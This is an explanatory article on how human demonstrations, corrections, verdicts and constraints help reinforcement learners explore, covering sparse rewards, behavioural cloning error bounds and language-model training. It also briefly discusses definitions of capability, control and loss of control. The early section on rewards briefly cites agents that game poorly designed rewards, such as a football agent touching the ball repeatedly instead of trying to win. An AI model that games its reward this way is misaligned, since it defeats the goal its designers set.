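# Human decisions as a guide to exploration in reinforcement learning: what they add to capability and to control

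## Learning by trial, by example and with a person in the loop

Reinforcement learning is a family of machine-learning methods in which a program attempts a task, receives a score, and adjusts itself to make high-scoring behaviour more frequent. Engineers use it to train robots, game-playing programs and language models. It is weakest at the start of training, because a program can reinforce only behaviour it has already produced, and on a hard task it may go on failing indefinitely. People can shorten this phase by showing the program what to do, starting it close to the goal, taking over when it goes wrong, or rating its attempts. Researchers disagree about the longer-run effects of such help, particularly whether human examples limit what a program can eventually do and whether they keep its behaviour under control.

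### One task: putting a plug into a socket

In *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) train a robot arm to push the electrical plug it is holding into a socket. Their set-up illustrates nearly all the basic terms.

The agent is the program that makes the decisions. The environment is everything it acts on, here the arm, the plug, the socket and the table. At each step the agent receives a state, a description of the present situation: images from two cameras on the robot's wrist, together with the arm's own readings of position, speed, force and grip. It answers with an action, a small change in the position and angle of the gripper, which takes six numbers to specify. (Strictly, the cameras supply an observation, since no camera shows the inside of the socket. Much of the literature lets "state" cover both.)

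The policy is the rule that turns states into actions. It is usually a neural network, and researchers write it as $\pi(a \mid s)$, the probability of choosing action $a$ in state $s$. Training changes these probabilities by adjusting the network's internal numbers, called weights.

A rollout is one attempt by the current policy, from the starting position to success or a time limit. The number of decisions in an attempt is the horizon, $H$. Liu and colleagues stop an attempt after 300 steps, and the limit for the plug task in *Event2Reward* (2026) is 190, so even a simple task that a person does without thinking can take a few hundred decisions.

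The reward is a number that scores what happened. In the plug task, it is 1 if the plug ends up properly in the socket and 0 otherwise. This is a sparse reward. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines a sparse reward as one that is zero for almost all states and actions, so the agent gets feedback only on the rare occasions when it reaches its goal. A dense reward changes as the attempt proceeds. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Industrial Insertion Tasks* (2019) uses both kinds for connector insertion. Its sparse reward is 1 when the computer detects a live USB connection, and its dense reward depends on the distance to the target. Dense rewards give more guidance, but someone has to design them, and a careless design rewards the wrong behavior. Murphy gives the example of a football-playing agent that gets a bonus for touching the ball and learns to touch it repeatedly instead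 of trying to win.

A rollout's return is the sum of its rewards. When the only reward is a 1 for success, the average return is the success rate.

### Scores and answers

The simplest kind of reinforcement learning works by comparison. The computer runs a group of rollouts, scores each of them, and then makes the actions in above-average rollouts more likely and those in below-average rollouts less likely. A common version for language models, which *Bottom-up Policy Optimization* (2025) sets out, gives rollout $i$ an advantage of

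$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)},$$

where $R_i$ is its return and the mean and standard deviation run over the group. Suppose that two of eight attempts succeed. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Every action in a rollout shares that rollout's advantage, including a pointless wiggle halfway through a successful insertion. Only over many rollouts do the wiggles cancel out. If all eight attempts fail, no attempt is above average and the group teaches nothing, which is the root of the exploration problem.

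A second kind of method learns to estimate the value $Q(s,a)$, the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and favours actions with high estimates. With either kind, the agent must also explore by taking actions that don't look best from what it has learned so far. One of the simplest strategies in Murphy's overview is to act at random with some small probability and otherwise take the action that looks best.

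Supervised learning needs no such search, because somebody supplies the answers. *Computational models of learning and synaptic plasticity* (2024) describes reinforcement learning as a weaker form of supervised learning for just this reason: the learner gets a score where it would otherwise get an explicit target. In the plug task, a person can steer the arm by hand controls while the computer records each state and the action that the person chose there. That record is a demonstration. Behavioural cloning trains the policy to predict the person's actions, by adjusting the weights to increase

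$$\sum_{(s,a)} \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

over all recorded pairs. A 200-step demonstration thus contains 200 answers, where a 200-step attempt with a sparse reward yields a single yes or no. The catch is that a copied policy makes small errors and can drift into situations that the person never recorded.

### Whose attempts the learner learns from

On-policy data come from the learner's own attempts with its current policy. Off-policy data come from any other source, such as a person, another program or, strictly speaking, an older version of the same policy. *On-Policy Distillation*, an article from the AI company Thinking Machines, explains the trade-off through chess. On-policy reinforcement learning is like playing without a coach. The result reflects your own moves, but you get it only once per game and it doesn't show which moves mattered. Off-policy imitation is like watching a grandmaster,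 who plays excellent moves but in positions that a beginner rarely reaches.

Methods that learn values can use human and robot data together. Moving the gripper two millimetres to the left has the same effect whoever moves it, so a person's recorded steps can inform the estimate of $Q$ as well as the robot's own can. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses this in its robot system, which keeps one store of human demonstrations, usually 20 to 30 of them, and another of experience from practice. Each training update draws equally on both, so the demonstrations still supply half the data however long the robot practises.

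### Language models as policies

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In the terms of the plug task, the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the environment only appends that token to the text. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 32,000 to 128,000 available actions per step and notes that the model needs no separate policy, because its ordinary output, a probability for every possible next token, is already a policy. The horizon is the maximum length of an answer. The reward can come from an automatic check of the finished text, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct, which makes it as sparse as the robot's.

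Developers train such a model in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text, most of it written by people. This training increases a sum of log-probabilities of what the writer did next, which has the same form as the objective in behavioural cloning. Pre-training therefore amounts to imitation, although few of the writers meant to demonstrate anything. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller, more deliberately chosen set of examples, such as worked solutions or model answers to users' questions. Reinforcement learning usually comes last, and the model it starts from is the base model.

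This order matters for any comparison with learning from scratch, meaning reinforcement learning that starts from random behaviour and uses no human examples. A robot or a game-playing program can in principle learn this way, but a language model pre-trained on human text cannot, even if no person takes part in its later reinforcement learning.

Researchers often measure a language model by pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ independent attempts at a problem succeeds. If a single attempt succeeds with probability $p$, then

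$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

With $p = 0.01$, pass@1 is 1 per cent and pass@100 is about 63 per cent. With $p = 0$, pass@$k$ is zero for every $k$. Evaluators can estimate pass@$k$ by drawing $n$ attempts, counting the $c$ correct ones, and computing the share of sets of $k$ attempts from those $n$ that contain at least one success, which is $1 - \binom{n-c}{k} / \binom{n}{k}$.

The ranking of two models by average score can reverse as $k$, the number of attempts per problem, changes. For example, a model that always solves half of the problems in a test and never solves the rest scores 50 per cent at any $k$. A model that solves each problem one time in ten scores 10 per cent at $k = 1$ and practically 100 per cent at $k = 100$. The first model is better for a user who wants one answer, but the second is more useful for a learning process that can pick out the successes and reinforce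 them. A claim that one model "can do more" than another should therefore specify $k$.

### What counts as a person in the loop

"Human in the loop" has several meanings. In *Reinforcement Learning Requires Human-in-the-Loop Framing and Approaches*, Taylor (2023) argues that all reinforcement learning qualifies, because people choose the problem, define the states and actions, write the reward function and decide when to deploy the result. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) use the phrase more narrowly, for people who review and approve an automated system's actions before it carries them out. Robotics papers such as *BEE* (2026) usually mean an operator who guides the robot while it practises.

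Questions about exploration call for a definition between these. Training is human-in-the-loop if people's decisions enter the learning process, whether by acting, setting starting points, correcting or judging. A demonstration counts even if the person made it months before training began. Writing a reward function beforehand does not count, because it defines success but leaves the learner to find out how to achieve it. Approving or vetoing a finished system's actions does not count either if nobody feeds those decisions back into training, because they then affect only the actions under review and not the policy. Taylor similarly separates the choices that any learning run requires from what he calls human-accelerated learning. *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Retzlaff, Das and colleagues, 2024) also draws a similar line, separating the learning phase from development, evaluation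 and deployment.

Learning by trial and learning by example sometimes overlap. Luo and colleagues compute their reward with a classifier, a small network trained on human-collected data to tell a finished task from an unfinished one. The reward function is fixed in advance, but it is based on particular human examples instead of a written formula.

A human decision can enter training in five ways, which differ in what the learner does with it.

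A policy can learn by copying human decisions. A person inserts a plug or writes out a proof, and training makes the policy more likely to take the same actions in the same situations.

A person's solution can give the learner a starting point partway through the task, such as a plug resting against its socket or the first half of a proof, and the learner must find the rest by trial and error. The person's work determines where the learner searches but leaves its later actions open.

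A human decision can be a correction. In the system of Luo and colleagues, an operator watches the robot practise and can take over at any moment with a hand-held controller. The resulting data are unusual because they combine the robot's own mistakes with the operator's recoveries from them. *BEE* notes that takeovers when failure is likely provide experience that a robot would rarely get by exploring alone.

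A human decision can be a verdict, as when an operator marks an attempt as a success or a failure, or a reader says which of two answers is better. A verdict contains no instructions, so it is useful only if the learner has produced something worth preferring. However, the judge does not need to be able to do the task.

And it can be a boundary to stay within. Retzlaff and colleagues mention experts who disallow certain actions during learning. For language models the usual boundary is a soft one. As *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) explains, the training objective rewards success but also keeps the policy near a reference policy, typically the model as it was after fine-tuning. In symbols, training maximises

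$$\mathbb{E}[R] - \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $D_{KL}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new policy's probabilities have moved from the old ones, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. Because the reference policy comes out of human writing, the penalty ties the model, at one remove, to how people write.

*LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems* (2025) instead sorts feedback into evaluative, corrective, guiding and implicit, and puts both demonstrations and spoken instructions under guidance. Sorting by use is helpful because one human act can have several uses. Liu and colleagues, for example, use a single recorded demonstration of a task in three ways. The learner trains on the recording directly, the software steers the robot arm back towards the recorded path when it strays, and when the arm gets stuck, the software returns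 it to a chosen point on that path and replays the next stretch.

### Capability and control

Capability is how well a system can do a task. Bengio and colleagues add that it holds under specific conditions. For example, a policy that inserts the plug every time may fail when somebody moves the socket ten centimetres.

Control is harder to define. Bengio and colleagues define it as the ability to influence a system's behaviour in a desired way, including adjusting or halting it. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), describes the risk that people lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, find both approaches too centred on the machine. For them, control is a person's or a society's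 ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On that definition, a robot can increase its owner's control just by becoming more capable. This is reasonable when discussing a society, but it makes it hard to ask whether capability and control ever diverge. Defining control more narrowly, as how far people can predict, limit and correct what a system does, keeps that question open.

Capability and control are easy to separate in the plug task. The share of attempts that succeed measures capability. Control concerns whether the arm ever presses hard enough to crack the socket, whether an engineer can predict its path, and whether a change to its training removes an unwanted behavior. A policy might succeed every time but use too much force, or it might be gentle and predictable but fail to insert the plug.

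A single human input can still change both capability and control. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes people stepping in when a robot's exploration becomes "unsafe or unproductive", and one takeover often solves both problems. An operator who lifts a jammed plug out of the socket prevents damage and also gives the robot an example of how to escape from a jam. *OHP-RL* (2026) describes the same two aims for human intervention in reinforcement learning, which are to keep exploration safe and to let the robot improve beyond what the intervening person did.

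The two effects may differ in size and duration. A limit on force protects the socket but may also prevent the firm push that a stiff socket requires. Judging attempts only by whether the plug is in raises the success rate but does not discourage ramming. An operator can step in to protect the equipment only while present. Once training ends, any remaining caution has to come from what the policy learned from the corrections or from limits that engineers leave in place.

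## Why trial and error fails when success is rare

If a program's current policy succeeds with probability $p$ per attempt, the first success takes $1/p$ attempts on average. The exploration problem is that $1/p$ can be far larger than the number of attempts anyone can run.

Swamy's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Efficient Interactive Learning*, distinguishes exploration ("experiencing the right outcomes") from specification (knowing whether an outcome was good or bad). In Go, specification is trivial because the rules settle who won, but exploration is hard because a beginner may never beat a strong opponent. A robot told to tidy a room has the reverse problem. It will produce many different arrangements, but somebody has to decide which ones count as tidy.

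A dense reward can make exploration easier but create a specification problem. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot that is rewarded for getting closer to a coffee machine and may end up in a dead end or drive through a wall.

### A lock with forty choices

If a lock opens only when $H$ two-way choices are all correct, and gives no sign of progress before then, a random attempt succeeds with probability $2^{-H}$. Opening the lock therefore takes $2^H$ attempts on average. For $H = 20$ that is 1,048,576 attempts, or 12 days at one per second. For $H = 40$ it is about 1.1 trillion, or 35,000 years. Keeping a list of failed combinations to avoid repeating them only halves the average.

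The Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* was for years the standard real example. To earn the first reward, the player must climb down a ladder, jump to a pole and then to a platform, climb down again, jump over an enemy and climb another ladder to a key (*Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning*, 2017). Random play earns a reward about once in half a million steps, according to *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (2018). DQN, a program that had learned many other Atari games, explored by occasionally acting at random and still scored zero after 200 million frames.

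Language models trained by group comparison run into the same problem, because a group in which every attempt fails leaves the policy unchanged. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds is pass@$n$, or $1 - (1-p)^n$. With $p = 0.001$, it is about 0.8 per cent for 8 attempts and 12 per cent for 128. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Knapsack RL*, also subtract $p^n$, because a group in which every attempt succeeds leaves the policy unchanged too. They calculate that a problem with $p = 0.01$ needs 100 attempts on average to produce both a success and a failure, and 229 for a 90 per cent chance of doing so.

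In ordinary training runs, every attempt at a problem can fail. When Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with 8 attempts per problem, the share of problems on which all 8 failed peaked near 95 per cent early on. It was still around 20 per cent late in training, when the model had mastered many of the other problems.

### What the argument assumes

The case against undirected search rests on three premises, all of which hold for the lock: reward comes only for complete success, the starting policy rarely makes the right choices, and the task has no structure that lets one attempt build on another. If any of them is false, the numbers are very different.

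| Change to the 40-choice lock | Average attempts |
|---|---|
| None | 1.1 trillion |
| It clicks after each right choice | 21 |
| The policy makes each choice correctly 90% of the time | 68 |
| Each attempt starts with only 5 choices left | 32 |
| The searcher can save its progress after every 5 choices | 256 short ones |

Saved progress is valuable because the attempts needed for each stage are added together instead of multiplied. In the last row, eight stages of five choices take $8 \times 2^5$ attempts, while the unbroken sequence takes $2^{40}$.

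### Rewarding partial progress

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, tested the effect of graded rewards on programming puzzles in a newly invented language, which no model could have seen in pre-training. Their 4-billion-parameter model failed every puzzle in one family, even with 128 attempts at each. Rewarding only programs that passed all the tests produced no improvement, because there were no successes to reinforce. Rewarding programs for the share of tests they passed helped at first, but performance levelled off after about 100 training steps, with under 0.01 per cent of programs fully correct.

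Training succeeded when the researchers used the two rewards in sequence, warming up on the graded reward and then switching to the all-or-nothing one. For about 450 steps fewer than 1 per cent of programs passed, and then the success rate rose abruptly to nearly 100 per cent. The graded reward had made complete solutions just common enough for the all-or-nothing reward to reinforce them, though it had not itself taught the model to solve the puzzles.

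In programming, at least, how rarely a model is rewarded is partly a design choice, because test cases make it easy to give partial credit. But Sun and colleagues note that grading the intermediate steps of a mathematical argument is expensive and hard to scale.

### Starting from a better policy

If a task has one correct sequence of actions, the chance of success is the product of the policy's probabilities for each of them:

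$$p = \prod_{t=1}^{H} \pi(a_t^* \mid s_t).$$

Small improvements at each step therefore compound. Over 40 steps, increasing the chance of success at each step from 50 to 90 per cent raises $p$ from about one in a trillion to about one in 68.

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, study how much depends on this starting point. They measure the base model's coverage by the largest ratio between the probability that the best policy gives an answer and the probability that the base model gives it:

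$$C_{\text{cov}} = \sup_{x,y} \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

The coverage coefficient $C_{\text{cov}}$ is roughly the number of answers one must draw from the base model to find a good one. For a policy that tosses a coin at each of the lock's 40 choices, it is $2^{40}$. Foster and colleagues prove that every algorithm in their framework must draw at least on the order of $C_{\text{cov}}$ or $\exp(R_{\max}/\beta)$ samples, whichever is smaller, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the base model. Clever exploration can greatly reduce the number of answers that need scoring, which matters when each score requires a person or a slow test, but it cannot reduce the number of samples drawn below this bound.

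The proof covers a simplified class of models, roughly those in which training changes only the last layer. Under further assumptions about how the value of partial answers behaves, a learner can also avoid the problem by exploring step by step. It then needs good coverage only of each next token, and for the lock the coverage ratio per token is only 2.

Most human input works by improving the learner's starting point. Pre-training on human text and copying demonstrations both make the right actions more likely. A guided start leaves the learner fewer actions to get right, and an operator who takes over carries an attempt past a point where it would have failed. Judgement is the main exception, because a person who rates partial attempts supplies reward and leaves the learner to find better actions itself.

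The help has to suit the model being trained. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *When All Rollouts Fail* that expert solutions often consist of steps the model would almost never take, so forcing it to copy them requires large changes and tends to produce superficial imitation. Their method applies only when all eight attempts at a problem fail. A second model, which can see an expert solution, then limits the next token to candidates that both models rank highly, and the model being trained picks among them. This produced a correct attempt in up to 80 per cent of the groups where all eight had failed.

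### Remembering where the search has been

Random action is a poor way to explore, even compared with other methods that use no human help. Osband, Van Roy and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions*, call it dithering and observe that it keeps retrying actions already known to be bad. In their alternative, deep exploration, the agent will take several unrewarding steps to reach a state it can learn from.

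The deep sea test in *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) shows how many attempts this can save. The agent descends an $N \times N$ grid, moving left or right at each row, and finds the reward only if it moves right every time. Dithering should need about $2^N$ attempts, as with the lock. But here the agent can see which square it is on, and a 40-row grid has only 1,600 squares, so an agent that steers towards unfamiliar squares soon runs out of them. In *Efficient Exploration via Epistemic-Risk-Seeking Policy Optimization* (2023), the number of attempts grew roughly with the square of the depth, and the method coped with grids on which dithering would need about $10^{75}$ attempts.

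In larger environments, the usual tool is a novelty bonus, an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar states. The simplest bonus is proportional to $1/\sqrt{N(s)}$, where $N(s)$ is the number of visits to state $s$. Video games have too many distinct screens for counting visits to work, so in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) train one network to predict the output of another, fixed network with random weights. The prediction is poor on unfamiliar screens and improves with repetition, so its error can serve as the bonus. This was the first method to beat the average human score on *Montezuma's Revenge* without demonstrations or access to the game's internal state.

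But a bonus for novelty can lead an agent to pass up information. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) describe a machine with an alarm that may or may not ever ring. At the start, an agent can either inspect the machine, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but leaves the display dark, or play with the display, which shows random digits and colours. They prove that, in attempts of 64 steps or more, every policy that maximises a count-based bonus skips the inspection. Bonuses for surprising observations have the same flaw. Rewarding the total reduction in uncertainty about the environment avoids this flaw if there are finitely many possible environments and the agent gives each some chance of being the real one.

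Ecoffet and colleagues identify two practical failures. An agent may lose track of a promising area once it has used up the bonus there (detachment), or its own random actions may stop it from getting back (derailment). Their method, Go-Explore, keeps an archive of the states it has reached, grouping similar ones together. It repeatedly picks a state, restores the simulator to that exact point so the agent doesn't have to find its way back, takes up to 100 mostly random actions, and adds anything new to the archive. A second phase uses the best action sequences as demonstrations to teach a policy to reproduce them when the game is less predictable.

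On *Montezuma's Revenge*, Go-Explore averaged 43,791 points, compared with 11,618 for the best earlier method under the same rules and 4,753 for the average human. When the researchers specified which features mattered, such as the room number and the keys held, it averaged 1.73 million, above the human world record of 1.2 million. They also tested it on a simulated robot arm that had to put an object on a particular shelf. A standard algorithm found no reward in a billion frames, and neither did a method with a count-based bonus that grouped states the same way as Go-Explore. Go-Explore found solutions for all four shelves, and the policies trained on those solutions succeeded in 99 per cent of trials.

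These results show that hard exploration doesn't always require human examples. But they depend on being able to return to an earlier state and to recognise a new one. Nobody can restore a real robot and a half-inserted plug to exactly an earlier state, although a variant of Go-Explore that returns using a learned policy still scored 97,728 with the human-chosen features. Returning is easy for a language model, because its state is just text. Recognising progress is much harder, because almost every partial proof is new and few lead to a complete one.

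### Automated exploration since 2025

Some recent methods keep the total number of attempts the same but divide them among problems more carefully. Li and colleagues move attempts from problems the model nearly always solves to those it rarely solves, giving some problems as many as 93. This raised average scores by 2 to 4 points, a gain that would otherwise have required about twice the computing. The method can't help when $p$ is so low that all 93 attempts fail.

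Varying the plan often works better than varying individual actions. In *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (Szot, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2026), the model writes a short strategy with extra randomness, then acts on it with less. It also sees some of its failed strategies and has to propose different ones. On a set of coding problems, the base model solved 69 per cent at least once in 2,048 attempts. After training, the strategy method solved 73 per cent on a single attempt, compared with 64 per cent for the best competing form of reinforcement learning. The strategy method must therefore have learned to solve some problems that the base model had failed 2,048 times. Random network distillation, which had worked well on *Montezuma's Revenge*, did worse on these problems than training with no exploration bonus.

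*Prompt Driven Exploration* (2026) applies a similar idea to robots that follow written instructions. One robot kept leaving a container partly off a dish rack. It succeeded, with no change to its weights, when the instruction said to put the container "completely" on the rack. A second model proposes such rewordings based on the robot's failures, which makes learning possible on some tasks where the robot's initial success rate was zero.

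Other methods change the problems the model trains on. In *Frontier Learning*, Faro, Ramesh and colleagues (2026) use a program that generates puzzles with adjustable settings, and favour settings at which the model succeeds only some of the time. Over a long run on one task, their method scored 71.8, against 33.3 for the baselines, but it requires a generator that can produce and check puzzles at every level of difficulty.

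In *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026) used competition mathematics problems that a 3-billion-parameter model had failed 128 times out of 128. One copy of the model wrote practice problems for another, and earned reward only if the practice improved the other copy's results on the hard problems, which the first copy never saw. On held-out hard problems, direct training gave a pass@32 of 9.6 per cent. Adding the practice problems raised this by 9.3 percentage points, while quadrupling the number of attempts in direct training raised it by only 2.8. Easier problems do not always help, however. The work on POPE, which starts practice from parts of human solutions, found that neither easier problems nor bonuses for more varied output helped on its hard problems.

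All these language-model methods start from models pre-trained on human text, which has already narrowed the search, so the methods automate only the last part of it. Training a model for tasks may even make it explore less, as *Look Before You Leap* (2026) found when it gave language agents 100 steps in an environment and no goal.

Sundaram and colleagues also compared the model-written problems with human-curated ones. The model-written problems gave 75 per cent of the gain from adding 6,750 human-curated problems on one benchmark, and 50 per cent on another. But 128 of the human-curated problems, picked at random, worked about as well as all 6,750, and using them didn't require the repeated training runs that the automated method needed to find its own.

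## Demonstrations as behaviour to copy

A demonstration addresses the exploration problem by showing the learner a complete success before its first attempt. A recording of one person opening the forty-choice lock contains all forty correct choices. A policy that reproduces it opens the lock on the first try, whereas random search takes 1.1 trillion attempts on average. But if the combination changes, the recording is useless and the learner has to search again.

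### From recordings to a policy

Behavioural cloning increases the policy's log-probabilities for the person's recorded actions. This is the same as minimising the logarithmic loss, where each recorded state-action pair contributes $\log(1/\pi(a \mid s))$. A pair contributes 0.11 if the policy gives the person's action a probability of 0.9, 0.69 if the probability is 0.5, and 4.6 if it is 0.01. Training therefore pushes hardest to raise the probability of recorded actions to which the policy gave very low probability. Theorists often use a simpler measure, the 0–1 loss, which is the share of recorded states where the policy picks a different action from the person.

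Neither loss involves a reward, so cloning copies a person's bad habits as faithfully as the good ones.

### How one mistake leads to others

If an operator always holds a plug straight, the demonstrations don't include straightening a tilted one, so a policy cloned from them has no example to follow when it tilts the plug. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that errors can therefore compound, with a loss that grows as the square of the number of steps in the task.

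Suppose that the policy makes a mistake with probability $\epsilon$ at each step, that each step done correctly earns one point, and that after a mistake the policy is lost and earns nothing more. The first mistake comes at step $t$ with probability $\epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{t-1}$ and costs the remaining $H-t+1$ steps, as *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains. The expected loss is

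$$\sum_{t=1}^{H} \epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{t-1}(H-t+1) \approx \frac{\epsilon H^2}{2}$$

when $\epsilon H$ is small. For $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $H = 100$, it is 4.9 steps.

The loss can be twice as large if the mistakes come early. A policy with a 10 per cent chance of a mistake at the first step and none afterwards also has an average error rate of 0.001, but it loses $0.1 \times 100 = 10$ steps, which is $\epsilon H^2$. If the policy could undo every mistake immediately, it would lose only $\epsilon H = 0.1$ steps.

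The loss grows with the square of the task's length partly because each step earns a point, so a longer task has more points to lose. The plug task gives a reward only for success. If any mistake caused failure, a cloned policy with the same error rate would fail in 9.5 per cent of 100-step attempts and 63 per cent of 1,000-step attempts.

### Are long tasks harder to copy?

This calculation holds the error rate fixed as the task gets longer. But a longer demonstration also contains more answers, so the error rate might fall. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, prove that under certain conditions it falls fast enough to cancel the effect of the horizon. For an expert who always does the same thing in the same state, cloning with the logarithmic loss guarantees, with probability at least $1-\delta$, that

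$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le \frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

Here $J(\pi^*)$ and $J(\hat\pi)$ are the average returns of the expert and the copy, $R$ is the largest possible return, $n$ is the number of demonstrations and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the learner chooses between. The horizon $H$ does not appear in the formula, so if the only reward is 1 for success, a 1,000-step task needs no more demonstrations than a 100-step task. If every step earns a point, $R$ equals $H$ and the loss grows in proportion to $H$ instead of $H^2$.

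The proof is based on whole attempts rather than single steps. The copy and the expert behave identically until they first disagree, so the chance that they ever disagree during an attempt is the same whichever of them is acting. It is therefore enough to make disagreement rare on the expert's own path, which the demonstrations record.

The result depends on several conditions:

- The learner must be able to represent the expert's policy exactly. A person who relies on the feel of the plug, which the robot's sensors may not capture, breaks this condition.
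- One set of weights must serve every step, as it does in nearly all practical systems. If each step has its own separate policy, $\log|\Pi|$ grows with $H$ and the square returns. This is the setting in which *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proved that no algorithm can avoid it.
- The expert must be consistent. If the expert's actions vary, the guaranteed error shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{n}$, and with a point per step the number of demonstrations needed can again grow as $H^2$.

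Foster, Block and Misra also prove that, without further assumptions, asking the expert what to do in states the learner has reached, as DAgger does, cannot improve on cloning's dependence on the horizon. They note that it may still help in practice, for example when the learner cannot represent the expert's policy exactly.

In experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game, the performance gap between the copy and the expert did not grow with the horizon, so the gap does not always grow with the square of the horizon. But the expert in both cases was a network trained by reinforcement learning, which is much easier for another network to imitate than a person is. These experiments therefore don't show that copies of people avoid this growth.

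### Actions on a continuous scale

A learner can copy a choice between a few buttons exactly, but a robot's action is a set of real numbers, so the copy is always slightly off. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that these small errors can grow exponentially with the horizon, even in a system that naturally damps out disturbances. The result covers every method that learns only from the expert's data and produces a smooth, deterministic policy based on the current state. Policies that use earlier states or certain kinds of randomness can avoid this growth, as can learning from sufficiently varied demonstrations.

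Most robot policies now predict a chunk of several actions at once and carry out some or all of them before choosing again. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) show in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* that, in smooth, predictable environments, the error of a policy that chooses one action at a time can grow as $2^H$ over a horizon of $H$ steps. With chunks of $k$ actions, it grows at most as $(k+1)^{H/k}$, provided the policy predicts the whole chunk well. For $H = 40$ and $k = 10$, the worst-case factor falls from about 1.1 trillion to about 15,000. In stable systems, according to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), even fairly short chunks stop the error from growing with the horizon.

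Lazzati and colleagues get the same bound for a policy that decides at every step using an observation from $k$ steps earlier, so the benefit of chunks need not come from making fewer decisions. Earlier states have had less time to drift away from the demonstrations, so they are more like the states the policy was trained on. On a set of 90 simulated household tasks with 50 human demonstrations each, policies succeeded 69 per cent of the time with current observations, 89 per cent with chunks and 94 per cent with delayed observations. Chunks did better on a tool-hanging task, with 75 per cent against 52 for delayed observations and 28 for current ones. The researchers attribute the difference to chunks combining predictions made from several different moments.

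Human habits explain some of the gain. In one drawer-opening task, the demonstrator reaches the handle, pauses for several steps and then pulls. The scene hardly changes during the pause, so a policy that sees only the current image can't tell whether the pause has just begun or is about to end. It learns to choose at random between waiting and pulling, which the person never did, and ends up in unfamiliar states.

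### Slow and inconsistent demonstrators

If people's pauses affect a policy trained to copy them, their skill should too. Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data*, using recordings of two experienced and two inexperienced operators. The simulated task was to place a square nut on a rod within 25 seconds. Policies trained on the inexperienced operators needed 1.55 times as many demonstrations to match the success rate of those trained on the experienced operators.

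Most of this difference came from speed. The inexperienced operators took almost twice as long over a demonstration, and the policies copied their slowness. With a 100-second limit, the ratio fell to 1.11. But in a second task, moving a can between bins, the ratio fell only from 1.88 to 1.61, so slowness is not always the main cause.

A set for the nut task drawn equally from the two groups needed 13 per cent more demonstrations than the groups' separate values predicted, and extra time did not reduce this excess. With 100 demonstrations and the longer limit, replacing half of the inexperienced operators' demonstrations with better ones from the experienced operators lowered the success rate from 52 to 47 per cent. Even combining demonstrations from the two experienced operators lowered success in a test with 40 demonstrations. A plausible reason is that a policy trained on two styles sometimes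 switches between them halfway through an attempt.

This makes it hard to decide what to do with flawed recordings. *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (2026) cites evidence that removing the worst demonstrations can improve a policy significantly, and that choosing recordings for variety alone does not always help. *Ambient Diffusion Policy* (2026) argues that filtering wastes data, but that training on everything teaches the harmful parts along with the useful ones. Its method trains policies that produce an action by starting from random noise and removing it in stages, and uses flawed recordings for only some of those stages.

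### Adding a reward

A reward lets the learner tell which of the copied actions were worth copying. The simplest way to combine copying with reward is to clone first and then continue with reinforcement learning. The learner can also keep training on the demonstrations alongside its own experience.

*Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (Hester, Vecerik and colleagues, 2017) describes DQfD, a method that learns values $Q(s,a)$ and stores experience in a replay memory, from which it draws examples for each update. A person played each of 42 Atari games between three and twelve times, and the program trained only on recordings of this play before it started playing.

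Learning values from demonstrations alone runs into a difficulty. The recordings show what followed the actions the person took, but not what would have followed the others. The network's estimates for those other actions are guesses, some of them far too high, and because each update uses the highest estimate for the next state, the bad guesses spread. DQfD prevents this with an additional loss,

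$$J_E = \max_a\left[Q(s,a) + \ell(a_E,a)\right] - Q(s,a_E),$$

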